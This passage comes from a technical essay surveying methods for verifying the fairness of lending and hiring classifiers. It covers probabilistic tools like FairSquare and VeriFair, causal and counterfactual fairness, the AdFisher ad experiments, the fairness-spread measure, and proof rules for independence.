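| Program | Minority hired | Others hired | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0.48 | unfair |
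| experience counts five times | 82% | 87% | 0.95 | fair |

The new program gives less weight to college rank, as Albarghouthi and colleagues intended. It also hires most applicants, so a company with few vacancies couldn't use this repair. Hiring most applicants by itself pushes the ratio of hiring rates towards 1. But the new program rejects about 18% of minority applicants and 13% of the others, so minority applicants are still a third more likely to be rejected.

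The proof also depends on the accuracy of the model. In this one, about 2% of applicants have a negative number of years of experience. More seriously, the minority's entire disadvantage is an assumption written into the model. If the model added nothing to minority applicants' college rank, FairSquare would find the original program perfectly fair. The random quantities in a FairSquare model must be independent draws from fixed distributions, so any correlation has to come from explicit steps like the one that adds 5 to the rank.

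Albarghouthi and colleagues used FairSquare to prove or disprove parity for decision trees, linear classifiers and simple neural networks generated from real datasets. But calculating volumes is hard, and it gets harder as the classifier grows. VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), avoids this calculation by simulating applicants and counting how many from each group the classifier accepts. It stops when the sample is large enough to decide whether the ratio is above the threshold.

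An answer based on samples can be wrong, unlike FairSquare's, but the user can make that risk tiny with little extra computation. By a standard inequality, about 18,000 independent samples are enough to estimate an acceptance rate to within one percentage point, with a 1 in 20 risk of error. Reducing the risk to one in ten billion takes about 119,000 samples, fewer than seven times as many. VeriFair's own inequality requires slightly more samples, because the tool checks after each one whether it can stop. Small groups also require more sampling. To estimate the minority's hiring rate, VeriFair generates applicants from the whole population and discards those outside the minority, who are five out of every six in the hiring example.

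Because VeriFair only has to run the classifier, it can handle far larger classifiers than earlier tools could. It has been applied to a recurrent neural network more than five orders of magnitude larger than any network those tools had verified. VeriFair still assumes a population model, however, and running the classifier on a hundred thousand simulated applicants doesn't show whether they resemble the real ones.

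Justicia, which Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel introduced in 2021, compares combinations of protected attributes. It writes the classifier as a logical formula in which the ordinary inputs are random and a solver sets the protected attributes. The solver finds the combination of race, sex and age that makes approval most likely, then the one that makes it least likely. This gives both the gap in the probability of approval and the two groups it separates, say young white men and older black women, without a separate calculation for every combination. Ghosh, Basu and Meel tested it on decision trees and linear classifiers. Justicia works mainly from the frequency of each input taken separately, so it captures correlations between inputs only roughly. In 2022 the same researchers published a method for linear classifiers that represents those correlations with a Bayesian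 network, a diagram of which inputs depend on which.

### Proof rules for independence

All three tools calculate probabilities, but other researchers reason about independence directly, much as one reasons about labels with security types. In *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2020), Gilles Barthe, Justin Hsu and Kevin Liao introduced proof rules built around a connective, written ∗, that joins two statements about independent parts of a program's memory. If "group ∗ score" holds before the program runs, then group and score are independent at that point.

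For c2, which approves scores of 8 and above, the proof takes one step. The assignment d := (score ≥ 8) reads only the score, and anything computed from the score alone is independent of everything the score is independent of. So "group ∗ d" holds at the end, which is demographic parity. This is the earlier lemma written as a proof rule, with the assumption about the population stated at the start. For the district program, we can't truthfully assume "group ∗ district" at the start, so the proof can't begin.

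The logic can also prove independence for some programs that use the attribute. Barthe, Hsu and Liao designed it for cryptography, where a program may encrypt a secret bit by flipping it whenever a random coin lands heads. The encrypted bit depends on the secret in every run, but it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the two are statistically independent. The loan program that approves one group on heads and the other on tails works the same way, with the group as the secret bit and the decision as the encrypted bit. A security type system rejects this program because it uses the group to decide, but the probabilistic logic proves that it satisfies parity.

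Their main examples are cryptographic protocols, such as one that lets a user fetch a record without the server learning which one. The logic suits protocols because the program generates the random values, so their independence follows from the code. In a loan program, the important randomness comes from the applicants, and the independence of group and score is a claim about society, which inspecting the code cannot support.

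Later logics extend the method to conditional independence, which is the statistical counterpart of non-interference. Jialu Bao and colleagues proposed one in 2021, and John Li, Amal Ahmed and Steven Holtzen published another, Lilac, in 2023. Bluebell, which Bao, Emanuele D'Osualdo and Azadeh Farzan presented in 2025, combines independence with reasoning about two runs of a program, and the proof that non-interference yields parity requires both. So far, people have mostly used these logics on small randomised algorithms and protocols, writing the proofs by hand.

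### Watching the decisions as they come

A model built from last year's census may not describe this year's applicants. A run-time monitor avoids this problem by observing the actual decisions. After each decision, it updates an estimate of a quantity such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, along with a margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) develops monitors for systems whose inner workings are hidden. The monitor doesn't need the code or a population model with known probabilities, but it does assume that the stream of applicants and decisions follows a Markov chain, a type of random process, whose probabilities stay fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) drops the assumption that the process stays fixed and studies sequences of coin tosses in which the coin's bias may change.

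The margins of error shrink slowly. After 1,000 decisions per group, the inequality used above for VeriFair puts both approval rates within 4.7 percentage points of the observed ones at 95% confidence, so the gap between them could be off by more than nine points. With 10,000 decisions per group, the margin for the gap is about three points. A large bank makes that many decisions quickly, but a small employer may never reach that number. If the population is changing, old decisions also become less relevant as new ones arrive.

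A monitor detects a gap between groups only after the lender has refused the people affected. Some researchers therefore work on shields, which can overrule a decision before it takes effect to keep the rates within a limit; *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) is a recent example. To hold two groups to equal rates, a shield has to use each applicant's group and sometimes change the decision because of it. If a lender adds a shield to a program proven to satisfy non-interference, the combined system may no longer satisfy non-interference.

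## The case for tracing causes from attribute to decision

On the fourth view, a decision is unfair if the protected attribute caused it. The attribute may cause it directly, as when a lender's program tests an applicant's age, or through other features, as when age affects where people live and the program uses the district. A refused applicant who complains "I would have got the loan if I were younger" is making a causal claim of this kind. A gap in approval rates doesn't settle whether she is right, because it concerns groups and may have other causes. A proof of non-interference doesn't settle it either, because it shows only that changing her age alone wouldn't change the decision, and if she were younger she might also live in a different district.

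### Interference as a causal effect

Non-interference is a claim about causes. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which X has an effect on Y if setting X to a different value changes the probabilities of Y while the other inputs stay fixed. For a classifier, X is g, Y is the decision and the other inputs are u. So g has an effect exactly when f(g₁, u) ≠ f(g₂, u) for some u and some pair of groups, which is when non-interference fails. Tschantz and colleagues prove the same equivalence for systems that make random choices and keep receiving inputs over time.

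The equivalence lets an auditor use the methods of experimental science when the code is secret. Resubmitting the same application with a different g works for a loan program but not for an advertising network, which changes as people use it and as advertisers alter their bids, so nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method can then establish interference or non-interference with certainty, because any outputs the auditor sees could have come from a system that ignores its inputs or from one that uses the attribute.

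Randomised experiments can give strong evidence of an effect, though not proof. Suppose an auditor starts ten fresh browsers, picks five at random for some treatment, and then counts the relevant ads each browser receives. There are 252 ways to choose five browsers out of ten. If the treatment has no effect, each browser would have received the same ads in either group, so the auditor's choice is no more likely than any of the other 251 to give the largest difference between the groups. The chance that it does so by luck is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Statisticians call this comparison a permutation test.

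Tschantz and colleagues tried the method on Google's text ads. In each of 20 runs, five of ten browsers visited websites about cars while the other five waited, and then all ten collected ads from the Times of India's website. The runs yielded 9,832 ads. A test based on the number of ads containing words such as "BMW" or "limo" found a significant effect at the 5% level in 18 of the 20 runs.

The choice of statistical test matters because browsers running side by side affect one another's ads. In one trial, a browser received 37 different ads when it ran alone and 25 when seven others ran with it. Many standard tests, including the common chi-squared test, assume that observations don't affect one another. When Tschantz and colleagues repeated the experiment with no treatment for either group, the chi-squared test still showed 12 significant differences. The permutation test, which doesn't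 need that assumption, showed one.

### What the advertising experiments found

The method that works for an interest in cars also works for protected attributes such as gender. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a tool for running such experiments on a larger scale. Google let users state their gender on a settings page. AdFisher started 1,000 browsers in batches of ten, set a random half of each batch to female and the other half to male, and sent them all to the same 100 websites about employment. It then collected the ads Google showed them on the Times of India's site.

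AdFisher used machine learning to select what to compare. It trained a classifier on the ads shown to 900 browsers to predict a browser's gender setting, and tested it on the other 100. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The ads that best identified the browsers set to male came from a career-coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000. Those browsers received the ads 1,852 times, and the browsers set to female received them 318 times.

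This is strong evidence that the gender setting affected the ads, but only for a short period in May 2014. Three repeats in July, on two news sites, found no significant difference, but the coaching ads had almost disappeared by then. In the closest repeat they appeared only 48 times, always to male browsers, which was too few for a firm conclusion. These results don't show that gender had stopped mattering. An experiment can reveal an effect but can't rule one out for inputs that nobody tried, whereas a proof from the code covers all inputs.

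The experiment also couldn't show who was responsible. Google may have used the setting itself, or the advertiser may have bid more for men. Since an outsider can't hold the advertisers' bids fixed, the finding applies to Google and its advertisers as one system. A regulator with access to their records could investigate further, as Datta and colleagues recommend.

All the browsers in the gender experiment visited the same websites, so the experiment could detect only a direct effect of the gender setting. Real men and women may visit different sites, partly because of their gender, and receive different ads as a result. The fourth view counts that as an effect of gender too. To detect this indirect effect, an auditor needs to know how gender changes the other inputs.

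### Causal models and counterfactual fairness

A causal model supplies this information as a list of equations. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows Pearl in dividing a person's features into observable variables and background variables. Each observable variable has an equation that computes it from other variables, and no variable may depend on itself, either directly or through others. The background variables stand for everything the model doesn't explain, such as talent or luck. Once we know their values, we can compute all the observable variables. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recompute whatever depends on it.

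Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example based loosely on a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. A tax authority predicts fraud from nationality N (1 for locals, 0 for immigrants) and income on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed equation is

income = 0.5 + 0.2 × N + background.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. Working out his counterfactual takes three steps:

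1. Abduction: infer Bob's background value from what we know about him. It is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Action: set N to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute his income, which becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Non-interference compares Bob with an immigrant who also has an income of 0.9, whereas counterfactual fairness compares him with one who has an income of 0.7, because in this model being an immigrant would have lowered his income by 0.2.

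In general the facts about a person don't pin down the background values exactly, so the definition uses probabilities. Write D(g) for the decision a person would receive if the model's equation for the protected attribute were replaced by the value g. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for all groups g₁ and g₂, all u and every decision d,

Pr[D(g₁) = d | G = g₁, U = u] = Pr[D(g₂) = d | G = g₁, U = u].

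Both sides describe the same real people, who belong to g₁ and have inputs u. The left side is the decision they get, and the right side is the decision they would have got as members of g₂.

Kusner and colleagues use policing to show why causes matter. In their example, a city wants to predict crime from past arrests, and past segregation affects where people of each race live. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if their residents break the law no more often. A model trained on arrests will then rate those residents as more dangerous, even if it predicts arrests accurately. More arrest data won't correct this. Someone has to specify that arrests reflect policing as well as crime, and a causal model is one way to do that.

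The easiest way to make a decision counterfactually fair is to use only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Changing the attribute then changes neither the inputs nor the decision computed from them. But this rule would let a lender use the race of an applicant's mother, because the applicant's race doesn't affect it. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who protects an attribute should normally protect its causes as well.

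Often no such inputs are available. Kusner and colleagues studied 21,790 American law students and tried to predict their first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. They believed that race and sex affect both inputs, so neither could be used directly. One of their predictors estimates a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, which they assume is independent of race and sex. The other subtracts from each score the part that race and sex predict and uses the remainder. The typical error was 0.929 for the knowledge predictor and 0.918 for the remainder predictor, against 0.873 for an ordinary model that uses everything. The increase in error is modest given the fairness the two predictors are meant to provide, but that fairness depends on the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues tested the ordinary model for counterfactual fairness on data generated from their own causal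 model, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in that causal model.

The predictor that uses remainders needs a student's race and sex to subtract their influence. Two students with identical scores can therefore get different predictions because of race, which non-interference forbids.

### Joining the model to the classifier

Teuber and Beckert noticed that a causal model is already a program. It takes the background values as input and computes a person's features one after another. Write b for all the background values except the one that determines the group, and let M(g, b) be the other inputs that the model computes for someone with group g and background b. Joining the model to the classifier gives one longer program,

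F(g, b) = f(g, M(g, b)).

With g labeled high and b low, as before, non-interference now means that F(g₁, b) = F(g₂, b) for all groups g₁ and g₂ and every background b. Only the background stays fixed, while the district, the income and any other feature can change with the group, because the program computes them after reading g.

For a deterministic classifier, F satisfies non-interference exactly when f is counterfactually fair, provided that every combination of g and b can occur. Non-interference implies counterfactual fairness because, if changing the group never changes the output of F for any b, then D(g₁) and D(g₂) are equal for every person, and so are their probabilities.

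For the other direction, suppose f is counterfactually fair. Take any b and any two groups g₁ and g₂, and let u = M(g₁, b). Everyone in g₁ with inputs u gets the decision d = f(g₁, u), so the left side of the definition is 1. The right side must then be 1 too, so all of these people would have got d as members of g₂. One of them has background b, so F(g₂, b) = d = F(g₁, b).

The proof relies on determinism to make the left side 1, so it doesn't cover the program that flips a coin and approves one group on heads and another on tails.

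The construction lets an auditor use existing tools for the fourth view, by giving F to KeY or a type checker without changing either tool. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) builds causal information into the proof rules themselves. Pearl's method is similar to self-composition. He draws a "twin network" with two copies of everything the attribute affects and one shared set of background variables.

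Counterfactual fairness also implies demographic parity if group and background are independent. This follows from the earlier result that non-interference gives parity when G and U are independent, with F in place of f and b in place of u. Independence is easier to assume here because the model's equations represent the connections between group and district or income. But it is still an assumption about people that a proof about F can't establish.

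### The fairness spread

A program either satisfies non-interference or does not, and most classifiers fail once a realistic causal model is added to the analysis. Teuber and Beckert therefore looked for a way to measure how badly a program fails.

One possible measure of unfairness is the chance that an observer who knows a person's unprotected attributes u and sees the decision can guess their protected attribute g in one try. In an example with a 98% majority, that chance is the same whether the program approves every member of the minority or none of them. A spy trying to learn g has good reason to use the fact that most people belong to the majority, but the size of the minority doesn't make a program that treats its members unfairly any less unfair.

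Their own measure, the fairness spread, leaves out the sizes of the groups. Let μ(g, u) be the probability that the program approves someone with group g and other inputs u. Then

S = Σᵤ Pr[U = u] × (largest μ(g, u) − smallest μ(g, u)),

where the largest and smallest are over all groups. For each u we take the gap between the best-treated and the worst-treated group, and then average over people's other inputs.

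The spread is closely related to guessing after all. Suppose there are n groups of equal size, and let V be the observer's chance of guessing correctly. For a given u, the observer does best by naming the group with the highest approval rate after an approval and the group with the highest refusal rate after a refusal. The chance of being right is

(1/n) × [largest μ + (1 − smallest μ)] = (1/n) × (1 + gap).

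Averaging over u gives V = (1 + S)/n, so S = n × V − 1. An auditor can therefore use a tool that computes V to compute the spread, as long as the tool is set to treat the groups as equal in size, whatever their real sizes.

Teuber and Beckert used counterSharp, which counts the possible outcomes of a C program. Here it counts the score-decision pairs that can occur for at least one group. With ten groups and ten equally common scores, V is that count divided by 100.

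| Program | Pairs of score and decision | Chance of guessing the group | Fairness spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 20 | 0.20 | 10 × 0.20 − 1 = 1.0 |
| c2 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 × 0.10 − 1 = 0 |
| c3 | 12 | 0.12 | 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2 |

c1 has the highest possible spread because the group matters at every score. c3 has a spread of 0.2 because the group matters only at scores 6 and 7, which a fifth of applicants have. If 30% of applicants have one of those scores, its spread rises to 0.3.

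For a deterministic yes-or-no program, the spread is the share of people whose decision would change if they belonged to some other group. Teuber and Beckert prove this for two groups and give the spread as an upper limit on that share for more than two. The spread equals the share for any number of groups, because if two groups get different decisions at the same u, one of those decisions must differ from the one the person received. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar measure, the Unfairness Score, as the fraction of people whose predicted label would change in this way.

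Opposite injustices cancel out in approval rates but not in the spread. The credit program that approves small loans for one gender and large loans for the other has equal approval rates but a spread of 1.0. Kusner and colleagues make the same argument against average effects, which can be zero even when a program strongly favours half of the people and strongly disfavours the rest.

The spread, however, depends only on the best- and worst-treated groups. c1 refuses one group in ten and scores 1.0, but a program that refused nine in ten would also score 1.0. An auditor who cares how many people are refused needs an additional measure.

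### When age affects the district

So far the credit score has had nothing to do with age. Teuber and Beckert next add an invented causal model in which it does, and join it to c2 and c3:

```
income   := a random number from 0 to 9
district := if group >= 6 then a random number from -1 to 5
            else a random number from -3 to 3
score    := income + district
```

All the values are whole numbers, each equally likely. People over sixty live in better districts, which adds two points to their score on average. The lender sees only the group and the score.

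The background of each applicant now consists of an income and two district values, one for each age range, though only one of them ever takes effect. Here are two applicants under sixty with the same income and the same actual district:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 |
| District, under sixty | 0 | 0 |
| District, over sixty | 2 | 0 |
| Score, under sixty | 6 | 6 |
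| Score, over sixty | 8 | 6 |
| c2 (needs 8 at any age) | refuses, but would approve if older | refuses at either age |
| c3 (needs 6, or 8 if over sixty) | approves at either age | approves, but would refuse if older |

c2 treats the first applicant unfairly, because being older would have meant a better district and a loan. c3 demands two more points from older people, which exactly offsets that advantage. For the second applicant there is no advantage to offset, and c3's higher threshold is what would make the difference.

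There are 10 × 7 × 7 = 490 equally likely backgrounds. Age changes c2's decision in 131 of them and c3's in 112, so the fairness spread is 0.27 for c2 and 0.23 for c3. With the causal model, c3 is therefore fairer than c2, even though c3 tests the applicant's age. Without the model, c2 was perfectly fair and c3 was not. The approval rates also favor c3, which approves 40% of each age range, while c2 approves 40% of older applicants and 21% of younger ones.

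The difference between 0.27 and 0.23 is small, and Teuber and Beckert do not offer the example it comes from as a description of real lending. But the example shows that a proof of non-interference for the classifier alone can lead someone who holds the fourth view to choose the wrong program. Teuber and Beckert use the same kind of calculation to support their claim that the car-insurance classifier that reads gender is the fairer one. Anyone who thinks a lender may legitimately consider the district, for example because a house secures the loan, can ask for a version of counterfactual fairness that exempts the causal path through the district.

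### Whether anyone knows the right model

All of these numbers depend on equations that somebody wrote. Kusner and colleagues admit that such equations generally cannot be refuted, even with data from experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

In the original district model, a person's two district values are unrelated, so someone who lives in a poor district at fifty might have lived in an excellent one had they been sixty-five. If the older value were instead always the younger value plus 2, older people's districts would still range evenly from −1 to 5 and younger people's from −3 to 3. Real applicants' records would look exactly the same, since each record contains only one of the two values.

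| | Unrelated districts | Older district = younger + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness spread of c2 | 131/490 = 0.27 | 13/70 = 0.19 |
| Fairness spread of c3 | 112/490 = 0.23 | 0 |

Under the new model, c3's extra two points offset the district advantage for every applicant, so c3 is counterfactually fair. Under the original model, a deterministic program that reads only the group and the score can't be counterfactually fair unless it gives everyone the same answer. A regulator couldn't determine which of the two models to believe by surveying applicants. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes the related criticism, from within the causal approach, that often no model with independent background variables, like the two district values in the original, can give the correct counterfactuals.

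Even the direction of the causes is often uncertain. An auditor can draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ such graphs, so they propose auditing with many plausible ones. They resample the data repeatedly, run a search algorithm on each sample to find graphs that fit it, and compute for each graph how often decisions switch when the protected attribute changes. The auditor then reports a range instead of a single number. A little outside knowledge can make the results much less variable. In a test with artificial data, telling the algorithm only that the protected attribute comes before the other two features cut the average variance of one classifier's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

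This answers doubts about the graph well, but not doubts about the equations. The two district models have the same graph, in which group affects district, and district and income affect score. Kusner and colleagues point to a method that handles rival equations by making a predictor approximately fair under several models at once. The method protects people only if one of the chosen models is close to the truth.

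Defenders of the fourth view can fairly reply that the other views also rest on assumptions about society, often unstated ones. A lender who relies on non-interference alone in effect assumes that the attribute affects nothing else, which few people would defend for race or age. Writing the equations down at least lets critics see the assumptions and dispute them. I think this is a good reason to publish a causal model, but a much weaker reason to trust a figure such as 0.23 when an equally plausible model gives 0.

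### Whether race or sex can be a switch

A more basic criticism is that "set race to another value" may have no definite meaning. One version of this criticism rests on the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that, on this principle, race and gender can't be causes because nobody could physically change them in an experiment.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to causal models' assumption of modularity, which means that we can change one causal path and leave the others as they were. A model might treat sex as one variable and the kind of work people expect of a woman as one of its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, we can't switch sex while holding those expectations fixed, or treat the expectations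 as something that sex produces. They suggest replacing diagrams of what a social category causes with diagrams of what makes it up.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To decide whether it is true, we have to imagine a Nora who is not Latina and choose what else about her stays the same. We could keep or change her family, language and neighbourhood, and different choices can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart want anyone who uses such counterfactuals to state these choices.

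Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not. Researchers already make some of these changes, for instance by putting randomly chosen names on job applications. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes several similar proposals. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change, and Naftali Weinberger proposes changing signals that reliably track a characteristic. The paper itself sides with those who restrict causal claims to things people can act on.

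The reply about signals works well for direct discrimination. AdFisher's gender setting is such a signal, and assigning it at random gives a clear meaning to the claim that gender affected the ads. Similarly, changing the name on an application shows how an employer responds to a name. But neither experiment shows what an applicant's grades or address would have been if she had grown up in another group, and the joined program needs that information.

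*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid the imaginary switch by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. These leave every equation in place and trace which background conditions would have led to the person belonging to another group. The auditor doesn't have to assume that race can change by itself, but still needs the equations and must decide which of the many possible alternative backgrounds to compare the person with.

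## Whether a proof rule can license ignoring the protected attribute

A type checker can show that a program ignores age using only the form of its code, whereas showing independence in a population usually requires data or a model. Some logicians have tried to combine the two with a proof rule that lets an auditor add a person's race or sex to what is known about them without changing the predicted outcome.

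### Premises that a proof never uses

Suppose a lender approves every score of 8 or more and an applicant has a score of 9. It follows that the lender approves the loan. If we then learn that the applicant is 70, the conclusion still follows, because the proof never used her age. Logicians call this step weakening. With Γ for a list of premises and ⊢ for "proves", the rule is:

if Γ ⊢ A, then Γ, B ⊢ A.

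This is already close to non-interference, and some type systems make the connection exact. Choudhury, Eades and colleagues (2020), in *A Graded Dependent Type System with a Usage-Aware Semantics (extended version)*, attach a number called a grade to each variable, which records how often the program uses it while running. Typing c2, the program that approves scores of 8 and above, takes three steps:

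1. The expression "score" uses the score once, so the score has grade 1.
2. Comparing it with the constant 8 adds no further use.
3. Weakening adds the group, at grade 0.

Weakening can add a variable only at grade 0. The program c3 tests the group to choose a threshold, so the group's grade there is at least 1 and the third step isn't available. In a function call, grades multiply. If a program passes the group once to a function that never uses it, the group's grade is 0 × 1 = 0, so a program may pass the attribute between functions as long as nothing uses it.

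Choudhury and colleagues prove that two runs give identical results if they differ only in the contents of grade-0 variables. The proof requires an arithmetic in which uses can't cancel. If 1 + 1 were 0, a variable that the program used twice would count as unused. The same rules handle security labels if levels of secrecy replace the numbers, with "private" as 0 and "public" as 1.

Abadi, Banerjee and colleagues (1999), in *A Core Calculus of Dependency*, had reached a similar guarantee by sealing values instead of counting uses. Their Dependency Core Calculus is a small language meant to capture what secure information flow has in common with other program analyses, such as slicing, which finds the parts of a program that affect a given result. As Bowman and Ahmed explain in *Noninterference for Free*, a program may open a value sealed at level H only inside an expression whose own result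 is protected at H. An ordinary yes-or-no answer isn't protected, since it could reveal the sealed value. The calculus therefore rejects a function that opens a sealed answer and returns it, but accepts one that seals it again first. Any function it accepts from a sealed yes-or-no value to an ordinary one must return the same result for either input. If a lender seals the applicant's group and leaves the decision unsealed, the decision has to be the same for every group.

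These proofs are easy to get wrong. Tse and Zdancewic translated the calculus into a standard typed language and argued that the translation preserves non-interference, but Shikuma and Igarashi found a counterexample to a key step. Bowman and Ahmed repaired the result for programs without recursion by translating into a more expressive language. *A Dependent Dependency Calculus (Extended Version)* (2022) later proved a similar theorem for dependent types, which can mention the values a program computes.

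### Why new facts change probabilities

Weakening is safe in these systems because a program can't respond to a variable it never uses. Probabilities behave differently. In an invented example from Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, a classifier gives a 60% chance of a loan to a 27-year-old woman who isn't white and is either married or divorced. Of women with her age and ethnicity, 45% are married and 10% are divorced, and the divorced ones have a 40% chance. If we learn that she is married, her chance becomes

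(0.60 × 0.55 − 0.40 × 0.10) / 0.45 ≈ 0.64.

If we learn that she is divorced, the probability falls to 0.40. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid when we add premises, a probability holds only for the facts we have taken into account.

The example comes from a calculus called TNDPQ, short for Typed Natural Deduction for Probabilistic Queries. Its statements have the form

σ |~ t : δₚ

where σ lists what we know about a person, t is the target (here, the loan), δ is one possible value of the target, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to that value. The calculus takes the classifier's answers as its axioms, so an auditor can use it without seeing the code.

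The classifier has to produce an output even when σ is incomplete. The program c2 can't produce one when the score is missing, so an auditor would have to add a population model like the ones FairSquare uses to apply TNDPQ to it.

Weakening in TNDPQ would let us add a protected attribute a with value α to σ and keep the same p. If p stays the same for every α, the classifier's answer for people who fit σ doesn't depend on the attribute. How much this proves depends on σ. The result is conditional independence if σ gives all of a person's other inputs, and demographic parity if σ is empty.

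An earlier calculus in the same family, from *Checking Trustworthiness of Probabilistic Computations in a Typed Natural Deduction System* (2022), limited weakening to assumptions that are independent of what they join. An auditor still needs a way to identify those assumptions. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (July 2025), Ceragioli and Primiero proposed using a causal graph to do this.

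### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables in a causal graph may be related even if no arrow joins them directly. With one variable in the middle, there are three possible shapes:

| Shape | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | age → district → credit score | ends related | ends independent |
| Fork | marital status ← age → income | ends related | ends independent |
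| Collider | group → university place ← talent | ends independent | ends related |

Colliders are the surprising case. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of each is talented. A university accepts everyone from A but only the talented members of B. In the whole population, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict whether they are talented. Among those admitted, half of group A and all of group B are talented, so learning that someone went to university makes their group informative about talent. Learning about a consequence of admission, such as a degree, can have the same effect.

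Ceragioli and Primiero allow weakening under two conditions:

1. No arrow joins the attribute and the target directly, in either direction.
2. The known facts block every path between them. They block a path if they include the middle variable of a chain or fork on it, or if the path has a collider and they include neither the collider nor anything it leads to.

The worked example has four arrows: age → marital status, age → income, age → loan and income → loan. The classifier gives a 27-year-old who earns 40,000 a year a 60% chance of a loan. We want to add that the applicant is married.

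1. No arrow joins marital status and the loan.
2. The path marital status ← age → loan has a fork at age. We know the applicant's age, so the path is blocked.
3. The path marital status ← age → income → loan has the same fork, so it is blocked too.
4. Both conditions hold, and we may conclude:

age: 27, income: 40,000, marital status: married |~ loan: yes, 0.60.

The same steps work for a divorced or single applicant, so marital status makes no difference for 27-year-olds on this income. If we knew only the income, the path through age would be open and the rule wouldn't apply. Married people tend to be older, so we could infer something about an applicant's age from their marital status, and age affects the loan.

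### Removing the effects of the attribute

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, also by Ceragioli and Primiero, extends the calculus to counterfactual fairness. The auditor changes the attribute, deletes every fact that the attribute affects, and queries the classifier again. Further proof rules check that the new description contains only facts that the change does not affect.

In their example, a married man has a test score of 1100, a doctorate, an income of 65,000 and five years of experience. The classifier gives him a 60% chance of a loan. In the assumed graph, marital status affects income and experience, so if we imagine him divorced, we must delete both. The classifier also gives 60% to a divorced man with a doctorate and a score of 1100, so it passes.

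This test deletes the affected features, which makes it cruder than Kusner and colleagues' definition, which recomputes them. In the childcare-benefits example, the calculus would compare Bob with an immigrant of unknown income rather than one whose income is 0.7.

Deleting facts can by itself change the classifier's answer. Suppose we set the married man's status to married, which should change nothing. If we still delete his income and experience, and his income is unusually high, the classifier may well give him a lower chance of a loan. An auditor could then mistake the effect of missing information for the effect of marital status. It is safer to compare a married man with a divorced man after deleting income and experience from both descriptions. That comparison shows whether marital status matters on average for people like him, but counterfactual fairness is a stricter requirement.

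### Two attributes at once

Ceragioli and Primiero argue that a classifier can be individually fair for each of two protected attributes and still unfair for the two together. This is a problem of intersectionality, which concerns people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women. Their example has 680 people who match on everything except two unnamed attributes. With sex and age in place of their symbols, the numbers who receive the favourable outcome are:

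| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Men | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
| Both sexes | 270 of 340 (79%) | 270 of 340 (79%) | 540 of 680 (79%) |

A classifier that learns these rates gives 79% to women, men, younger people and older people. But it gives older women 75% and younger women 90%.

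This can't happen with full non-interference. Let g be sex, h be age and u be everything else. If the classifier satisfies non-interference for each attribute separately, then

f(g₁, h₁, u) = f(g₂, h₁, u) = f(g₂, h₂, u).

The first step changes only sex and the second changes only age, so the separate proofs for sex and age combine into one for the pair. The classifier in the table fails at the first step because younger women get 90% and younger men get 75%, so it was never fair with respect to sex in this sense.

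The failure arises because testing sex alone leaves age unspecified, so the classifier returns an average over ages and the two opposite gaps cancel. In the version published in December 2025, Ceragioli and Primiero define the test for a set of protected attributes and hold only the unprotected ones fixed. The example shows a weakness of averages that demographic parity shares. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this weakness fairness gerrymandering in 2018. It is a danger for anyone who audits a hidden classifier with data on only one protected attribute.

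The combined proof assumes that every combination is possible, since it passes through a person with sex g₂ and age h₁. In a town with two ethnic groups, each with its own religion, no two residents differ in religion alone or in ethnicity alone. A lender that approves one group and refuses the other would pass both separate tests on the town's residents. It would still fail non-interference over all possible inputs, because those include combinations nobody in the town has.

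For probabilities, a rule called contraction combines two attributes correctly. If the decision is independent of sex, and is also independent of age once we know the person's sex, then it is independent of the two together. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) proves the rule sound as an addition to the probabilistic logic Lilac. In the table, the second premise is false because among women the rate is 90% for the younger and 75% for the older.

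### When the graph is wrong

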